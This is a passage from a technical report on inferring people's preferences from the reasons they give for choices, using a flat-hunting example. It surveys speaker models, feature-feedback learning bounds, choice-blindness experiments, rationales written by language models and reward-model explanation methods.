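| Softmax over contribution × rarity | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| In proportion to contribution × commonness | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.66 |

Whichever form the rule takes, a preference for rare features makes this remark less informative. The table includes the last row because people tend to cite the common factor when either factor would have been enough. F has no disadvantages compared with G, so quiet or the commute alone would have been enough reason to choose it. A tenant who is explaining the choice, and not how good F is, might therefore cite the common factor.

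A reason is better evidence when it goes against the speaker's habits. If a tenant who follows the toy rule had said "because it is quiet" even though quiet flats are common, the probability of H1 would have risen to 0.66.

### Unmentioned features again

The same formula shows what the learner should infer from the three features the tenant left out when explaining A over B. Dryness, which the flats share, and the commute, which favours B, were not candidate reasons for choosing A. Under all the rules above, their weights don't affect the choice of words, so the learner should infer nothing about those weights from the tenant's silence.

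The balcony is different, because the tenant could have cited it. Suppose the learner knows the other weights and thinks a balcony is equally likely to be worth 0 or 3. The choice of A alone raises the probability that the tenant values balconies from 50% to 57%, because A's lead would be bigger if they did. But a tenant who valued the balcony as much as quiet would have mentioned quiet only half the time, while one who didn't value it would always have mentioned quiet, having no other reason to give. Hearing "because it is quieter" therefore lowers the probability to 40%. The tenant's silence about the balcony is evidence that they don't value it, but it doesn't force the balcony's weight to zero, as the exhaustive reading would.

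### Deriving the speaker model

Jeon and colleagues show how to derive a speaker model instead of making one up. They treat feedback as a choice from a set of options, and when the feedback is language, the options are the things the person could have said. A sentence has no reward of its own, so they add a grounding function, which maps each sentence to the behaviour it would lead to. They assume people tend to say whatever leads to better behaviour. For example, a robot that stands still obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water". But someone who wanted the robot to stand still would have said so, and the robot can infer that they wanted something else. Jeon and colleagues show that this is equivalent to the rational speech acts model, the chain of literal listener, speaker and pragmatic listener that *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* applies to causes.

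To apply the idea to the tenant, suppose they treat "because of the short commute" as a hint for finding other flats, and expect the listener to pick a random flat that has a short commute. If features vary independently across the city, flats with a given feature are better than the average flat by

weight × (1 − share of flats that have the feature).

A random flat with a given feature beats the city average by the feature's contribution times its rarity. Under H1, a short commute adds 1.6 in this way, while quiet adds only 0.6 because most flats are quiet. Jeon and colleagues' formula then gives the softmax over contribution × rarity in the table. A speaker who wants to be useful therefore has a reason to mention rare features, apart from any psychological tendency to notice them. The tenant, however, may just be answering the question.

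Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, model the speaker's purpose explicitly. A speaker who knows which mushrooms are good advises a listener who has to pick one from a patch of three, and who may later have to choose from other patches alone. The speaker can give an instruction, such as to take the spotted red mushroom, or a description, such as that blue is worth −2. The usefulness of an utterance is

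(1/H) × reward in this patch + (1 − 1/H) × average reward across all patches,

where H, the horizon, is the number of choices the listener will make before getting more advice. In simulations, instructions worked best when H was 1, and descriptions worked better at longer horizons. In one example, a speaker with a short horizon pointed to the best mushroom in the patch. With a long enough horizon, the speaker described the value of green, although colour green had no bearing on the patch in front of them, because it was the most important feature overall.

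Dryness is like green in that example. A tenant with a long horizon would want the learner to know that damp flats are terrible, even when choosing between two dry ones. But "because it is dry" can't answer "why A rather than B?" when both flats are dry, so the question imposes a short horizon. A learner that wants to know what matters beyond this choice should also ask what it needs to know to find other flats. Sumers and colleagues' descriptions also contain more information than a typical reason, since they state a feature's exact value, whereas "because it is quieter" gives only the direction.

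The listener model infers the speaker's rewards from the utterance, and can learn something about features the speaker didn't mention. In an online experiment, the speaker model predicted what people said, and the listener model recovered their reward functions.

Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, study something closer to the tenant's remark. A user says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" about a flight that is also expensive. A learner that looked only at the flight might conclude that the user likes expensive flights, just as the choice of A suggested that the tenant disliked short commutes. The user's words suggest instead that the airline mattered, and that they may still prefer cheap flights, other things being equal. Lin and colleagues' speaker model is a mixture:

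P(words | weights) = α × P(words that pick out the best flight) + (1 − α) × P(words that describe the weights).

The parameter α measures how "nearsighted" the speaker is. The researchers estimated both parts of the speaker model largely from data, by training neural networks on human messages. To collect the messages, they gave one player a randomly generated set of preferences over eight flight features and had that player help a partner choose flights over several rounds. The 813 games produced 2,568 messages. Some players described only the flight in front of them ("i like the flight that is $64"). Others tried to list all their preferences but still left the trade-offs unclear.

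The full model was 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than models that treated the messages only as descriptions of flights. This supports the idea that wording carries extra information about preferences. But the test set was the 91 games with the highest scores, where the players had understood each other best, so the benefit could be smaller with ordinary speakers. The researchers also tried modelling a speaker who, when describing the weights, reasons about what a listener would infer, but this didn't improve the results.

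### When the learner doesn't know what is rare

The toy rule requires the learner to know which features the tenant considers unusual. Suppose the learner doesn't know this and considers two possibilities equally likely: either 20% of the flats the tenant has in mind have short commutes and 80% are quiet, or the reverse. Pairing each possibility with H1 or H2 gives four combinations. After the tenant says "because of the short commute", their probabilities are as follows.

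| | H1: quiet matters more | H2: commute matters more |
|---|---|---|
| Short commutes are the unusual feature | 36% | 43% |
| Quiet is the unusual feature | 7% | 14% |

The probability that the commute matters more has risen from 50% to about 56%, and the probability that the tenant finds short commutes unusual has risen to 79%. The remark is mostly evidence about the flats the tenant is used to, and only weak evidence about what they value.

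*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* derives a similar inference about causes. A listener who doesn't know which of two causes is abnormal concludes that it is probably the cited one. The derivation assumes the listener has already ruled out the case where either cause alone would have been enough. The learner can't always rule this out for the tenant.

### When the speaker model is wrong

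A learner with a wrong model of how people pick reasons can do worse than one with no such model. Suppose H1 is true and the tenant follows the toy rule, but the learner assumes a softmax over contributions. The tenant explains ten choices between pairs like F and G, citing the commute seven times and quiet three times, which is about what the toy rule predicts. Each mention of the commute multiplies the learner's odds on H2 by e, and each mention of quiet divides them by e, so the learner ends up 98% confident in the false conclusion that the commute matters more. A learner using the difference reading would still be at 50%, and one with the right speaker model would be 69% confident in H1.

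In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) study this risk for people who demonstrate a task to a robot. A literal human just does the task well, while a pedagogic human acts to teach the robot what the task is. A literal robot assumes the human is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes they are pedagogic. In one example, the robot must learn whether it may walk on the grass. If it may, a literal human is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, but a pedagogic human always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees the human take the pavement. A literal robot should be two-thirds confident that the grass is off limits. A pedagogic robot will be certain, which is a mistake if the human was literal and just happened to take the pavement.

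Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairings always rank in the same order, from best to worst:

1. pedagogic human, pedagogic robot;
2. pedagogic human, literal robot;
3. literal human, literal robot;
4. literal human, pedagogic robot.

The proof has three steps. The pedagogic robot is by definition the best response to a pedagogic human, so the first pairing is at least as good as the second. A pedagogic human is by definition at least as helpful to a literal robot as a literal human is, so the second is at least as good as the third. The literal robot is the best response to a literal human, so the third is at least as good as the fourth.

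The theorem shows that the literal robot has the better worst case, but not how large the differences in performance are. The pedagogic robot could still do better on average if most people teach deliberately and robots gain a lot from knowing this.

Milli and Dragan also tested the robots on demonstrations from 60 people, who moved through a grid whose coloured tiles could be safe or dangerous. Some were trying to score points, while others knew that a learner would see their demonstration. The literal robot inferred the rewards from the first group more accurately than the pedagogic robot did, as the theorem predicts. It also did slightly better with the second group, where the pedagogic robot should have had the advantage, although that difference wasn't statistically significant.

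Part of the reason may be that not everyone who was supposed to teach did so. The pedagogic model fit better than the literal model for only 70% of the people in the second group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mix, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody identified.

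These results are about movements rather than words. For a tenant's reasons, the closest equivalent of the literal robot is a learner that assumes the tenant could have picked any true reason. The ten explanations above show the same danger, since only the learner with the more ambitious speaker model became confident of something false.

### Uncertainty about the speaker

One response is to have the learner infer which of several kinds of speaker it is dealing with. Sumers and colleagues have it infer the speaker's horizon together with the rewards, and report that this can reduce the harm from a wrong assumption. Milli and Dragan gave the pedagogic robot a model in which people mix literal and pedagogic behaviour. This model predicted the demonstrations much better but didn't improve the robot's inferences.

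The paper gives a small example in which the model that predicts the data better leads to worse inferences. Two reward functions can each produce three signals, but they share only the middle one. In nine observations, the middle signal came once from the first reward and twice from the second. In one model, each reward produces the middle signal a third of the time. This model predicts the data better, but a learner using it learns nothing from that signal. Another model exaggerates how often the second reward produces the signal, so it predicts the data worse but makes the learner lean towards the second reward, which is usually right. (The paper misprints the second model's score as 8/81, which would reverse the conclusion. The correct value is 4/27.) However, the result depends on the learner starting with even odds, although six of the nine observations came from the second reward. With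 odds that matched the data, the model that predicted better would also have led to better inferences.

A learner that is unsure how the tenant chooses explanations avoids overconfidence, but still can't be sure whether the tenant cares more about quiet or the commute. Suppose it considers the softmax and the toy rule equally likely, and hears the same ten explanations. It ends up 59% confident in H2, instead of 98%. More explanations of the same kind wouldn't help much, because two of the possible tenants cite the commute almost equally often. One who cares more about quiet and follows the toy rule cites it 72.7% of the time, and one who cares more about the commute and follows the softmax cites it 73.1% of the time.

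A follow-up question works better. The learner can ask the tenant to choose between a quiet flat with a long commute and a noisy flat with a short one, and can interpret the answer without knowing how the tenant picks reasons. If the tenant takes the quiet flat, the learner's confidence in H2 drops from 59% to 34%. The learner that was 98% confident would need four such answers in a row to get back to even odds.

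Jeon and colleagues give a general rule for deciding what to ask. The learner works out how much each question would reduce its uncertainty on average, and asks the one that would reduce it most, allowing for how much of the person's time it takes. The answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds and no chance of error gives one bit of information. If H1 and H2 start out equally likely, the choice between the quiet flat and the short commute gives 0.16 bits on average. Another explanation of a choice like F over G, from a tenant who follows the toy rule, gives 0.02 bits. Asking the tenant to choose between F and G again gives no information.

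Reasons can still help a learner that hasn't already narrowed the question to two features, as this one had. That learner may not know which comparison to offer, and a reason could point it to the right one. Similarly, Jeon and colleagues found in simulations that demonstrations were the most informative feedback at first, when the robot knew little about the reward, and that comparisons became more informative later.

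In each new round of Lin and colleagues' game, the partner could guess which flight the user wanted or ask for another message. Guessing correctly without asking earned more points, while a wrong guess penalized both players. The user therefore had a reason to say things that would still be useful in later rounds.

### A teacher who names one feature

All of these models assign probabilities to what people say. In a separate line of theory, researchers study how many mistakes a learner could make in the worst case if a teacher explained each one. This work began in 2018 with *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*, by Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, who use film recommendation as a motivating example. Someone who says they liked a film and adds "I really like John Hurt" tells the system far more about what to suggest next than a thumbs up would.

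In their protocol, which Bar Oz and colleagues later generalised, the learner supports each answer with an earlier case, and the teacher corrects mistakes by naming a feature that separates the new case from the earlier one. For example, if the learner calls a seahorse a mammal because it resembles a horse, the teacher might answer "fish" and name the feature "lives in water".

Dasgupta and colleagues assume that the cases fall into m hidden groups, such as land mammals, marine mammals and bony fish. Everything in a group has the same label, and any two groups with different labels can be separated by a single feature. When the teacher names a feature that separates a seahorse from a horse, it must be true of the seahorse's whole group and false of the horse's whole group. It doesn't have to separate all fish from all mammals, so the teacher can name "lives in water" even though whales live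 in water too.

This assumption lets the learner generalise, as its third premise did when it went from one pair of flats to all of them. It is more flexible than a weighted sum, because any decision tree with m endpoints satisfies it. So the second tenant, who cares about quiet only in dry flats, could be such a teacher when sorting flats into acceptable and unacceptable.

The learner keeps a list of rules, each based on an earlier case. After the mistake about the seahorse, it adds "does not live in water" to the rule based on the horse. If no rule covers a new case, it guesses a default label, and starts a new rule if that guess is wrong. Every mistake therefore adds one condition to the list. Each group can have at most one rule, because a rule always covers the whole group of the case it came from. A rule can have at most m conditions, because each condition excludes an entire group,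 which will never trigger the same mistake again. So the learner makes at most m² mistakes.

The bound doesn't depend on the number of available features, so it holds even if there are infinitely many. This is useful for preferences, where the list of things that might matter is very long. In a small demonstration with 101 animals and seven labels, the learner made 14 mistakes before it classified every animal correctly. A program acted as the teacher, choosing at random among the features that separated the two animals.

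A reviewer for NIPS (2018), which published the paper, was concerned that the method seems to leave all the work of building the model to the user. The teacher does supply every condition in the rules, though only one at a time and only after a mistake. The amount of work depends on m, which can be very large when people trade features off against each other. Suppose a tenant accepts any flat with at least 11 of 20 equally important features. If the teacher can name only those features, the acceptable flats alone need 167,960 groups, one for each way of choosing 11 features from 20. The bound is then more than 28 billion mistakes, although only about a million different flats are possible.

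### What mistakes by the teacher cost

The original result also assumes that the teacher never errs. In *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, Dasgupta and Sabato (2020) allow up to k exceptions, which can be errors or awkward cases such as the platypus. They show that if each exception gets its own group so that the original algorithm can still be used, even a single group with exceptions can require more groups than there are features, which makes the bound useless when the features are unlimited. They also prove that no algorithm can do better than order m² when there are no exceptions.

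Their own algorithm tolerates exceptions, but its upper bound on mistakes is high, at 915 for 10 groups and 5 exceptions. Sabato (2022), in *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback*, reduces this bound to 140 with a small change, deleting any rule that reaches m conditions, where m is the number of groups. A rule based on correct feedback never gets that long, so the algorithm deletes only rules affected by an exception. With k exceptions, the new bound is m(m − 1) + mk, so each exception can cause up to m further mistakes. If every group has a different label, another of Sabato's algorithms reduces this to about six mistakes per exception on average.

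Bar Oz and colleagues show that errors can do more damage with other kinds of teacher. In their framework, a worst-case counterpart of the selection reading, the learner knows the possible teachers and how each one picks features. If the learner can guarantee at most d mistakes with a perfect teacher, it can guarantee at most (k + 1)d + k mistakes with k exceptions. For some sets of teachers, no algorithm does much better.

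The proof uses teachers whose explanations are useless until the learner has collected d of them about the same earlier case. If the teacher mislabelled that case, the explanations never become useful, but the learner can't tell until it has made d mistakes. When d is 5, a teacher that errs in 5% of rounds can force the learner to be wrong in about 20% of rounds, however long it continues. A learner given only labels, 5% of them wrong, could reduce its mistake rate to about 5% on any problem it could learn from perfect labels with a limited number of mistakes.

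## Whether stated reasons are the real ones

Even the most cautious interpretation of "because it is quieter" assumes that quietness counted in A's favour. But perhaps the tenant took A because they saw it last, on a sunny afternoon, and mentioned noise because people choosing flats usually do. They might value quiet all the same, in which case the reply would be true of their values and false of their choice. It would still be weaker evidence, since a tenant who didn't mind noise could have given the same reply. (The calculations about flats in this section are this report's own.)

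### What people know about their own reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often can't tell what influenced their judgments. In their best-known study, 52 passers-by said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers suggested it could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it. Position also affected the choices of 378 people who compared four different nightgowns.

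In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Across eight tasks like this, the word pairs raised the frequency of the answers they were meant to prompt, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

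People also reported influences that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, but 86% of those who read the passage said it had increased the scene's impact.

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain their decisions by judging which causes would be plausible, much as an outsider would, rather than by remembering how they decided. In support, they report that people who had only read about an experiment predicted the same influences that its participants claimed. A stranger who saw the listings for A and B could likewise guess "because it is quieter". If the tenant's reply is only such a guess, the learner finds out what people generally like about flats but learns nothing about this tenant.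 The same theory implies that people will often be right when the real influence is noticeable and plausible. Noise in a flat fits that description much better than position on a table.

The experiments have limits, some of which Nisbett and Wilson pointed out themselves. The word pairs may have been only one of several causes, so a student who credited their mother's detergent could have been right that it mattered more than the word pairs. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Critics soon added that the paper never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report. A reanalysis of a related study also found evidence that its participants had access to theirs.

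More recently, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that researchers have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself. On that view, a shopper might correctly report choosing a pair of stockings because it seemed finer, without knowing that its position made it seem so. This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but it only partly helps a learner. The learner could infer that the shopper values fine stockings, but would be wrong to infer that the chosen pair was finer.

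### Explaining a choice nobody made

A stated reason is usually hard to prove false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, got around this by asking people to explain choices they hadn't made. A researcher showed each participant two photographs of women whom other people had judged equally attractive, and the participant picked the one they found more attractive (Scientific American, *When Free Choice Is an Illusion*). In some trials the researchers secretly switched the photographs before asking for reasons. According to Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, participants noticed only 13% of the switches at the time. When they missed a switch, they explained why they had preferred the face they had rejected.

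This effect is called choice blindness. The British Psychological Society reported that participants' explanations of real and switched choices did not differ in emotional engagement, detail or confidence. It also reported Johansson's view that interviews afterwards ruled out participants having noticed the switch but been afraid to say so.

Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, repeated the experiment with jam and tea, and shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. Shoppers detected no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, which suggests that the effect isn't limited to choices that are nearly a toss-up.

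Wu applied the method to the comparisons that developers use to train chatbots. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of answers. For four of the pairs, the page asking them to justify their choice showed the rejected answer, labelled as their choice. Participants explicitly objected in only 9% of the 200 switched trials. One participant chose an answer that explained how Venus came to be associated with Lucifer, then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", although Wu notes that the rejected answer contained factual errors.

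The remaining 91% probably includes people who noticed something. Language models classified the justifications and counted a switch as detected only if the participant mentioned it there. Eleven people mentioned a switch in at least one justification, and another nine described it only in the final questionnaire. Some justifications also referred to features of the answer the person had originally chosen. The stakes were also low. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, so many choices may have been close to guesses.

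The experiment casts doubt on stated reasons more directly than on preference labels, because it shows that people can give a fluent reason that played no part in their choice. Wu treats the result as a threat to the labels, but nobody switches the answers in ordinary annotation, so the recorded choice is still the one the person made.

However, such a reason may still reflect something the person values. Suppose an agent hands the tenant, who chose A, the details of B and asks why they chose it. "Because of the shorter commute" would be a false account of their choice. But the tenant does value a short commute, and didn't mention this when explaining their preference for A. A learner using the difference reading would therefore reach a true conclusion. A learner using a full speaker model would do worse, because the model also takes into account the tenant's supposed choice of B.

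### When explaining changes the preference

Explaining a choice can also change what the person prefers afterwards. Wu cites studies in which people later chose the faces they wrongly believed they had picked before, and in which their voting intentions shifted after researchers secretly reversed their answers to a political survey.

In a 1991 experiment by Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler, students tasted five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Some students listed their reasons for liking or disliking each jam before rating it. Their ratings had an average correlation of .11 with the experts' ranking, compared with .55 for students who gave no reasons. Wilson and Schooler suggested that people who look for reasons find the ones that are easy to put into words, and then adjust their preferences to match.

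In a 1993 study by Wilson, Schooler and others, students chose a poster to take home. Those who had first analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their poster a few weeks later than those who hadn't. This is better evidence that they misjudged what they liked than disagreement with experts would be. A learner should therefore ask for the choice first and the reason second. Otherwise the choice may reflect whatever the person found easiest to put into words.

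Explaining can also narrow what people notice. In *The surprising consequences of engaging in contrastive explanation*, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo had 340 adults look for noisy patterns that predicted an outcome. The most accurate predictions required finding more than one kind of pattern, but participants who committed to a single contrast were less likely to discover the others. Similarly, a tenant who keeps explaining choices by comparing noise levels might fail to notice how often the commute decides them.

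Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder found in *The Hazards of Explanation* that explaining encourages people to look for broad patterns, which hinders learning when there are exceptions. The tenant who cares about quiet only in dry flats has a preference with this kind of exception, and explaining it might lead them to believe that they always prefer quiet. But both sets of experiments are about learning facts rather than reporting preferences, so they only suggest that this could happen.

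### Reasons written by language models

Since collecting reasons from people is expensive, several researchers have had language models write them. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, showed a model two answers, told it which one had won, and asked it to explain why. They then trained a chatbot on both the verdicts and these explanations, which they call rationales. Their starting point is the identity

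P(choice, rationale) = P(choice) × P(rationale | choice).

The training objective adds the logarithm of the second factor, multiplied by an adjustable weight, to the usual objective for learning from comparisons. Adding this term improved the chatbot's win rate against the model it started from by 8 to 9%, and in some cases training needed only a third of the data. It also reduced the bias towards long answers.

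The selection reading multiplies the same two probabilities, but it assumes that the person who made the choice also explained it. In this case, an annotator made the choice and a model wrote the rationale. The model's only information about the annotator is which answer they picked, so its rationale can't contain anything more about them. If one tenant picks A because it's quiet and another picks it for the balcony, a model given only the listings and the choice will write the same kind of rationale for both.

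Better training results don't show that the stated reasons are the real ones. The rationales may help because they bring in the model's general knowledge of what tends to make an answer good, such as accuracy, and so steer the chatbot away from accidental features such as length. This would work just as well if no annotator had thought about accuracy. Just and colleagues also show mathematically that rationales can reduce the data needed if they are highly informative about the preference. A rationale whose author has already seen the verdict can easily meet that condition, whatever the annotator's reason was.

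The same gap appears in other projects. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) reports that giving GPT-4o a user's choice and asking for the reason behind it worked better than asking it to predict the choice. The *PALMs* (2026) project generated rationales for both chosen and rejected answers, based on psychological ideas such as personality and moral foundations. Two human experts rated 600 of these rationales on how well each applied its assigned idea to a description of the person. This tests whether the rationales were well written, not whether the person had reasoned that way.

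Language models can also give reasons for choices they didn't make. Wu had fifteen models choose between two answers, then calmly told them they had preferred the other. Nine accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7% when its first reply gave a verdict without reasons, so it may have been catching the error by rereading its explanation. These models are older than today's best, which may do better.

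### Testing a reason by changing the options

A better test of a reason is to change the feature it names. If quietness is why A beats B, then making B quiet should raise B's value, and making A noisy should lower A's. Quietness passes both tests under the tenant's true reward, since B would rise from 8 to 11 and A would fall from 9 to 6. The balcony fails both because changing it would not affect either score.

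He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, turned this test into a training method in September 2026. Their system explains why a reward model, a network trained to score chatbot answers, gave one answer a higher score than another. It works as follows:

1. A small language model learns to imitate GPT-4o's explanations of such scores.
2. It proposes several features that are stronger in the higher-scoring answer.
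3. A second language model adds each feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible.
4. The reward model scores the edited answers.
5. The explainer learns to prefer features that moved both scores in the expected direction over those that did not.

He and colleagues tested the result on 300 new pairs for each of three reward models. The table gives the share of explanations that passed both tests when the explainer was built on the small model Qwen3-4B.

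| Reward model | Earlier contrastive method | GPT-4o | RewardExplainer, before feedback | RewardExplainer, after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 21% | 36% | 32% | 48% |
| Skywork | 23% | 35% | 27% | 41% |
| RM-Mistral | 19% | 38% | 38% | 43% |

Training on the feedback helped in every case, but more than half the explanations still failed at least one test. A plausible explanation can be misleading, because it is much easier to name a real difference between two answers than one that affected the score. For FsfairX, a language model identified the higher-scoring answer from GPT-4o's explanations 75% of the time, but only 36% of those explanations passed both tests.

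The earlier method chooses from a fixed list of general attributes, such as clarity. For FsfairX, 27% of the method's explanations passed the test that adds the attribute, and 28% passed the test that removes it. If the two tests were independent, about 8% would pass both, but 21% did. Many of the failures therefore probably have a common cause, perhaps that the attribute didn't clearly separate the two original answers.

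The test is also fairly easy to pass, because any movement in the right direction counts. In one example, the explanation was that the better answer invited the user to say which type of wave they meant. Removing the invitation lowered that answer's score by only 0.31, though the gap between the two answers was 8.78. Adding it to the worse answer raised that answer's score by 2.47, but the edit also replaced an irrelevant question about waves on the moon, which could account for some of the improvement. Like the difference reading, the test shows that a feature mattered, but not how much of the preference it explains.

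If a score is a weighted sum of features, adding a feature to one option and removing it from the other would change the scores by equal amounts. When He and colleagues tested a feature described as clarifying the context, adding it to one answer raised that answer's score by 5.56, but removing it from the other lowered the score by only 0.33. Either the edits weren't equivalent or the feature's value depended on the rest of the answer, as the value of quiet did for the second tenant.

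RewardExplainer explains reward models, not the people whose choices trained them. A reward model can score an edited answer immediately and gives it the same score every time. People make noisy choices instead of giving scores, and they may remember their earlier explanation and try to be consistent with it.

A human version would therefore need to hide the edited options among other comparisons, preferably some time later. Suppose the learner offers the tenant A again, along with a version of B that is also quiet. The tenant will switch to B with probability 0.88. Another tenant might also say "because it is quieter" but really value the balcony at 3 and not care about noise. This tenant will switch with probability only 0.27, from ordinary inconsistency. If the learner starts out thinking the two kinds of tenant are equally likely, a single switch makes it 77% confident that the reason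 was genuine.

The learner could instead show different versions to different people, as Nisbett and Wilson did with the scene from *Rabbit, Run*. This avoids the problem of memory, but it reveals only average effects. Noise might influence people on average without influencing a particular tenant.

### Comparing reasons with statistical predictors

Researchers can also look for features that predict people's choices and check whether people mention them. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to describe how pairs of chatbot answers differ. This type of network breaks complicated data into a small number of recurring features. For each dataset it learned 32 features, about four of which were active in a typical pair. A language model then described each feature in words, such as "uses emojis".

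An early version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, reported that 5 to 10 such concepts accounted for much of the predictable preference signal in six datasets, and the full paper covers seven. The features predicted preferences with an average score of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a reward model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A short list of concepts therefore seems to capture much of what a reward model learns. The researchers excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, where correctness may matter more than any of these concepts.

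Comparing this list with people's own reasons requires a dataset that contains both. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced one called Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in five countries. Annotators wrote reasons for 44% of the comparisons, and human auditors checked the quality of those reasons. An earlier dataset, PRISM, generally collected comments only at the end of a conversation, which makes it harder to link a comment to a particular choice.

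Movva and colleagues took 5,000 pairs from Community Alignment and had a language model check whether the annotator's reason matched any of the active features, meaning those on which the two answers differed. It did in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for the same number of random inactive features. This is good evidence that people mention real differences between the answers, but those differences needn't have influenced the choice. The tenant's reason would count as a match whether they mentioned the quiet or the balcony. The features that do predict choices may not cause them either, as Movva and colleagues acknowledge, so stated reasons and predictive features can't simply be used to check each other.

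Smaller datasets collect reasons in other ways, which affects what a learner can infer from them. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 annotators compared research reports and gave the "dominant reason" for each choice in one to three sentences. Asking for the dominant reason should discourage annotators from citing a minor but unusual difference, but it also means they leave out lesser reasons. In *Multi-Agent Synergy-Driven Iterative Visual Narrative Synthesis* (2025), professionals compared presentations separately on content, coherence and design. They had to write a reason for each judgment and choose up to three tags from a list. With a fixed list, the learner knows what else the person could have chosen, so unchosen tags are more informative than omissions from free text.

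### When the reason and the choice disagree

A stated reason can correct a misreading of a statistical pattern. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 34 percentage points. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to what the user had asked. Without reasons, a learner might conclude instead that people dislike sustainability, even though three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A written reason such as "this doesn't answer my question" would have made the actual objection clear.

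A general pattern also shouldn't override what one person says about themselves. Annotators in the same dataset strongly preferred bullet points to paragraphs on average, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. If someone in that minority says they chose an answer because it was in paragraphs, the average is a poor reason to doubt them.

The learner should also trust a reason less if people are likely to make it up. Suppose the tenant is equally likely to value quiet at 3 and the balcony at nothing, or the reverse. Suppose also that half of people's explanations are genuine, and the other half are made up to sound plausible, with nine in ten of those being "quieter" and the rest "the balcony". Hearing "because it is quieter" would then make the learner only 68% confident that the tenant values quiet. Hearing "because of the balcony" would make it 92% confident that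 the tenant values the balcony, because people rarely make up that reason. Methods such as ReCouPLe, which assume that reasons are reliable, would trust both replies equally.

If the tenant says "because it is quieter" and switches to B once B is quiet too, the learner's confidence that this was the real reason rises from 68% to 87%. If the tenant stays with A, it falls to 26%.

The problem is harder when the learner knows what caused a choice but the person wouldn't endorse that cause. A shopper who picked a pair of stockings because it was on the right presumably doesn't want a machine to keep offering whatever is on the right. Their stated reason, that the pair seemed better made, is a false explanation of the choice but a better guide to what they want from stockings. On this view, the learner should give more weight to a considered reason, because it expresses the standard the person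 was trying to apply. Wu similarly suggests that people could state their criteria before they choose.

The experiments with jam and posters are evidence against relying too heavily on stated reasons. People who thought about their reasons first made choices they were less happy with later, perhaps because the criteria they could put into words weren't the ones that mattered most to them. People can also give a respectable reason in place of the real one. The learner therefore needs evidence beyond the stated reason itself that the person would stand by it.

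One way to check a stated reason is to show the person what follows from it. *From Weights to Words* (2026) is about expressing a preference model's inferences in ordinary language and editing them. A learner could tell a tenant, "I think you would accept a longer commute to get a quieter flat," and describe a flat it would recommend on that basis. If the tenant rejects the flat but still says that quiet matters more, the learner should ask about that flat before changing the weight it gives to quiet, because the tenant may have noticed something missing from the learner's list of features.

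When a person's choice conflicts with a value, the person's own reasons should not always decide the matter. On LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 31 points, and users often preferred toxic content to a refusal. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on up to 1,000 such comparisons, which raised the reward model's accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2% with no detectable loss elsewhere. The users may have known exactly why they disliked the refusals, but the researchers overrode their choices because the answers could do harm. That was a judgment about what a chatbot should be allowed to do, not a correction of what those users wanted.
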